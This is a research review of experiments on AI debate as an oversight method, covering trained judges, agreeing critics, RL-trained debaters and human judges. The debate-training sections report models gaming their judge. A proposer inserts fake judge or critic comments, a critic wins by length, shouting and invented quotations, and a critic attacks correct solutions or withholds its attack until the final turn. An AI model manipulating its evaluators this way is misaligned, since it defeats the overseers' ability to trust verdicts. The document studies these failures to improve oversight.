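In 2024, Kenton and colleagues gave two reasons for not giving up on debate after its weak results in closed tasks. First, nobody had trained the judges to judge debates. Developers mostly fine-tune models to answer questions directly and compare fine-tuning methods on benchmarks in that format, so a model may be better prepared to answer alone than to weigh two arguments. The team suspected that after a little training on debates, judges would answer more accurately with a debate than alone. Second, nobody had trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts.

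Researchers have since tested both ideas on tasks with no hidden text. The 2024 pattern seems to hold without any training, since *Inference only debate experiments using math problems* got broadly similar results. Each experiment below changes several parts of the 2024 design at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

### Training the judge

*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates*, from late 2024, was an early test of trained judges. It used questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten possible answers. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debated each question, one arguing for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the most plausible of the nine wrong answers, which gave the debater defending it a better case than in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, where the wrong answer was usually picked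 at random.

The researchers fine-tuned each judge on 500 debates labelled with the correct answers. Because this training can also teach a judge about the questions themselves, they trained a second, "blind" copy of each judge on the same questions and answers without the debates. They then tested both copies on 1,000 questions.

| What the trained judge saw | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
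| Question and two answers (blind) | 69.20% | 73.0% |
| Also a debate between copies of GPT-4o | 73.15% | 79.25% |
| The same, with the best of four drafts per turn | 75.20% | 79.75% |

These are gains of about 4 to 7 points over a fair baseline in which the judge answers unaided. Without judge training, the same researchers found no benefit from debate on closed questions, which matches the 2024 result. That supports the first hypothesis, though the evidence comes from one dataset and two judges, both from the same company as the debaters.

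It's less clear that the judges were learning from the debaters' greater ability. When GPT-4o mini judged debates between copies of itself, it still reached 77.65 percent, a gain about three-quarters as large as the one it got from GPT-4o's debates. Debates may help such a judge partly by giving it written reasoning to read. But GPT-3.5 gained only half a point from debates between copies of itself, so the stronger debaters do seem to have mattered for that judge.

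The benefit of training disappeared when the researchers trained judges on debates from a mixture of weak and strong debaters, presumably because the judges learned to ignore the debates. Anyone supervising a superhuman AI would also have correct answers for only the easier questions, so a judge trained this way would have to generalize to harder ones, and the researchers didn't test whether it could.

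### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues trained neither side, but changed the debate format and used much newer models. A proposer writes a solution to a problem, a critic decides whether to agree with it, and a weaker judge rules on whether it is correct. So there is no given pair of answers, as there was in 2024, and neither the proposer nor the critic has to argue against its own assessment. The problems were 976 programming-contest questions and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one.

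Their measure, macro-F1, is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. The F1 score for correct solutions is

2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *FP* the number of incorrect ones it accepts, and *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects. The score for incorrect solutions uses the same formula with the roles exchanged. That is why always agreeing with Claude Opus 4.6, which was right 60.8 percent of the time, earns a judge only 0.378: its F1 is 121.6 / 160.8 = 0.756 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones.

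Debate raised macro-F1 substantially in three of five pairings compared with open consultancy, which has no critic. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking in a reviewed set of correct verdicts.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked for itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
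| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions that debate needs to succeed. The critic has to be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge has to check the critic's objections. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges tended to summarise what the critic had written instead of working through the problem.

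Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so these results can't show whether each condition is necessary. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models, so general ability could explain much of the pattern. The paper presents the conditions as a hypothesis.

The team's later analysis is also in some tension with the second condition. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1. In the June 2026 update, Elasky and colleagues report that the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, the share of cases it labels correctly, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic much of the time. Part of the drop must come from the questions, since the critic is wrong more often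 on harder ones. But a judge can write out its own check and still follow the critic, and the column on checking would not show this.

#### Which baseline did debate beat?

Open consultancy is a different baseline from the judge answering unaided. Elasky and colleagues had the judges solve the problems alone, and Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the puzzles, but a judge may be able to check a solution that it could not have found. The closest match to the 2024 baseline is a judge that sees the problem and the proposed solution but no arguments.

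In the June scores, debate beat the solution-only judge by 15 to 19 points of macro-F1 in the three successful pairings above, which is stronger evidence for debate than its gain over consultancy. On a new set of mathematics problems, the conclusion depends on the baseline. With gpt-oss-20B as judge, macro-F1 was 0.746 after debate, 0.682 after consultancy and 0.750 when the judge saw only the solution. The consultant's arguments lowered the judge's score, while debate left it almost unchanged. With the stronger Qwen judge on the same problems, debate scored 15.5 points higher than consultancy and about 5 points higher than the solution alone.

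A researcher who had worked on earlier debate studies raised two objections in a comment on the post. The first was that macro-F1 could favour debate automatically, because it penalises lopsided guessing and consultancy makes judges say "correct" more often. Elasky and colleagues responded by reporting plain accuracy. The main result held on that measure too, with accuracy rising by 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairings on code and puzzles and not changing significantly in the other two.

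The second objection was that a critic who may agree is not an adversary, so the method is closer to a grader with an assistant. The team accepted this description. The results therefore provide little evidence on whether a judge can cope with a debater that is trying to mislead it. Every debate in the 2024 experiment included such a debater by design.

### Training the debaters

Arnesen, Rein and Michael had already raised judge accuracy by training debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), but they used QuALITY and hid the story from the judge. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a test on competition mathematics, where the judge sees the whole problem.

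A single model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash plays both sides. As Alice it solves a problem, and as Bob it criticises the solution. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed during training. It votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. In the baseline, the same judge rates Alice's solution without Bob's criticism. In both conditions, the researchers use the correct answers only to measure what the model has learned, not to train it.

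The main outcome in this design is how well Alice solves new problems after training on the judge's verdicts, whereas the 2024 closed tasks measured whether the judge picked the right answer. Alice also chooses her own answer. The model starts slightly below the judge's own accuracy of 66.7 percent and soon overtakes it, so the capability gap develops during training.

Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.74 percent with debate and 72.63 percent without. A third version, trained directly on the correct answers, peaked at 77.30 percent and served as an approximate ceiling. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

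(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45 percent.

The 45 percent figure makes a gain of 2 points sound large, and it depends on a ceiling from a single training run. If another run had peaked one point higher, the figure would have been 37 percent. The comparison also uses each method's peak accuracy, which favours the baseline. Without Bob, accuracy fell after its peak, and developers who have no correct answers can't tell when to stop training. With debate, accuracy levelled off near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the 2-point gain, and that seems right.

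#### What the judge did during training

The baseline fell because Alice learned to fool the judge by inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or from Bob. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of Alice's solutions by the time training was 30 percent complete, and in nearly all by 60 percent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when verdicts always match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it. The coefficient fell steadily without Bob but held up much longer with him.

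This is the clearest support so far for the second hypothesis. The 2024 experiment could test judges only on arguments from models that had never been trained against those judges. Some of debate's value may come from preventing a decline in judge accuracy that appears only after a lot of training.

Training also made later turns useful in some runs, whereas Kenton et al. had found no benefit from them in 2024. In one set of runs, the team weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge stayed more reliable when Alice could reply to Bob than when there was only a single critique, and Alice became almost as accurate as she had been with the normal judge and one critique. Her reply made no difference with the normal judge.

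#### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate worked only after the team limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because length swayed the judge. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to the team's blog post. Even with limits, Bob used bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. He also invented quotations when the judge was the weakened one. Under one version of his prompt, Bob was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because only attacks were rewarded.

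Kenton and colleagues can tolerate some of this because they keep only Alice's solutions after training and use Bob to put her under pressure. However, some errors can't be explained within the 150-word limit, and these may be the subtle ones that a weak judge most needs help with.

In another experiment, the team trained Bob with the correct answers to see what was limiting his performance. He learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth. The 2024 transcripts of logic puzzles showed the same weakness, as judges failed to act on correct criticism.

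In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained debaters in a similar way on easier mathematics problems. The debaters' solutions also became more accurate, and with a weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic. But the judge became less reliable during training, rejecting more and more correct solutions as the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version of the game, the critic would first agree with the solution and then attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

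Solutions were able to improve while the judge got worse because, in this kind of training, the model learns from how each attempt scores relative to other attempts at the same problem, so a correct solution only needs to be rejected less often than an incorrect one. Wells and colleagues advise against reading much into the comparison with other methods, since they report a single random seed and had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

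The two teams disagree about what debate training does to a judge, and the word limit is one plausible reason. Another, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that the model Wells and colleagues used could already solve most of the problems, so Wells's team had to restrict the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement.

It's also unsettled whether the critic needs training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating many attempts and keeping those that the judge scored highest. On code, puzzles and formal proofs, optimising the proposer against an unchanging critic worked about as well as optimising both. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, using an unchanging critic worked no better than having no critic. Selecting among attempts can only find behaviour that a model already shows occasionally,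 but long training can produce new tricks, and a critic may need training to keep up with them.

### People as judges

All the judges so far were language models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited people online and showed each person one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates concerned 100 pairs of statements about science and technology. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market, and the false one was that it only funded exploratory research and then lost interest.

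This experiment is closer to the 2024 closed tasks than the other recent experiments are, because it had two given answers, the researchers assigned the sides, and nobody had trained the debaters to debate. The main difference, apart from the human judges, is that each judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards, with the first choice serving as the unaided baseline.

People were right 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards (p = 0.028). With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no real change. However, the groups were small (the percentages fit 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy), so the 9-point difference in final accuracy could easily be chance. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. Two other groups, who read debates before discussing them, started near 50 percent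 and gained 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests.

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
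| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Accuracy rose for GPT-5.2 and fell for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, and only these two changes were statistically significant. Accuracy also fell for two other small models.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters to learn much, and Gemma-3-4B too weak to follow them. People fit this pattern poorly, since they knew the least about the topics and still improved. The kind of gap may matter more than its size. Most of the people did not know the facts but could follow an argument about them, whereas the larger models had probably been trained on them already, so debate could add little. If so, experiments with model judges could understate how much debate helps people on questions of fact. But each question needs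 only one piece of specialist knowledge, so the experiment can't show whether people could follow a debate about a long proof or a large program.
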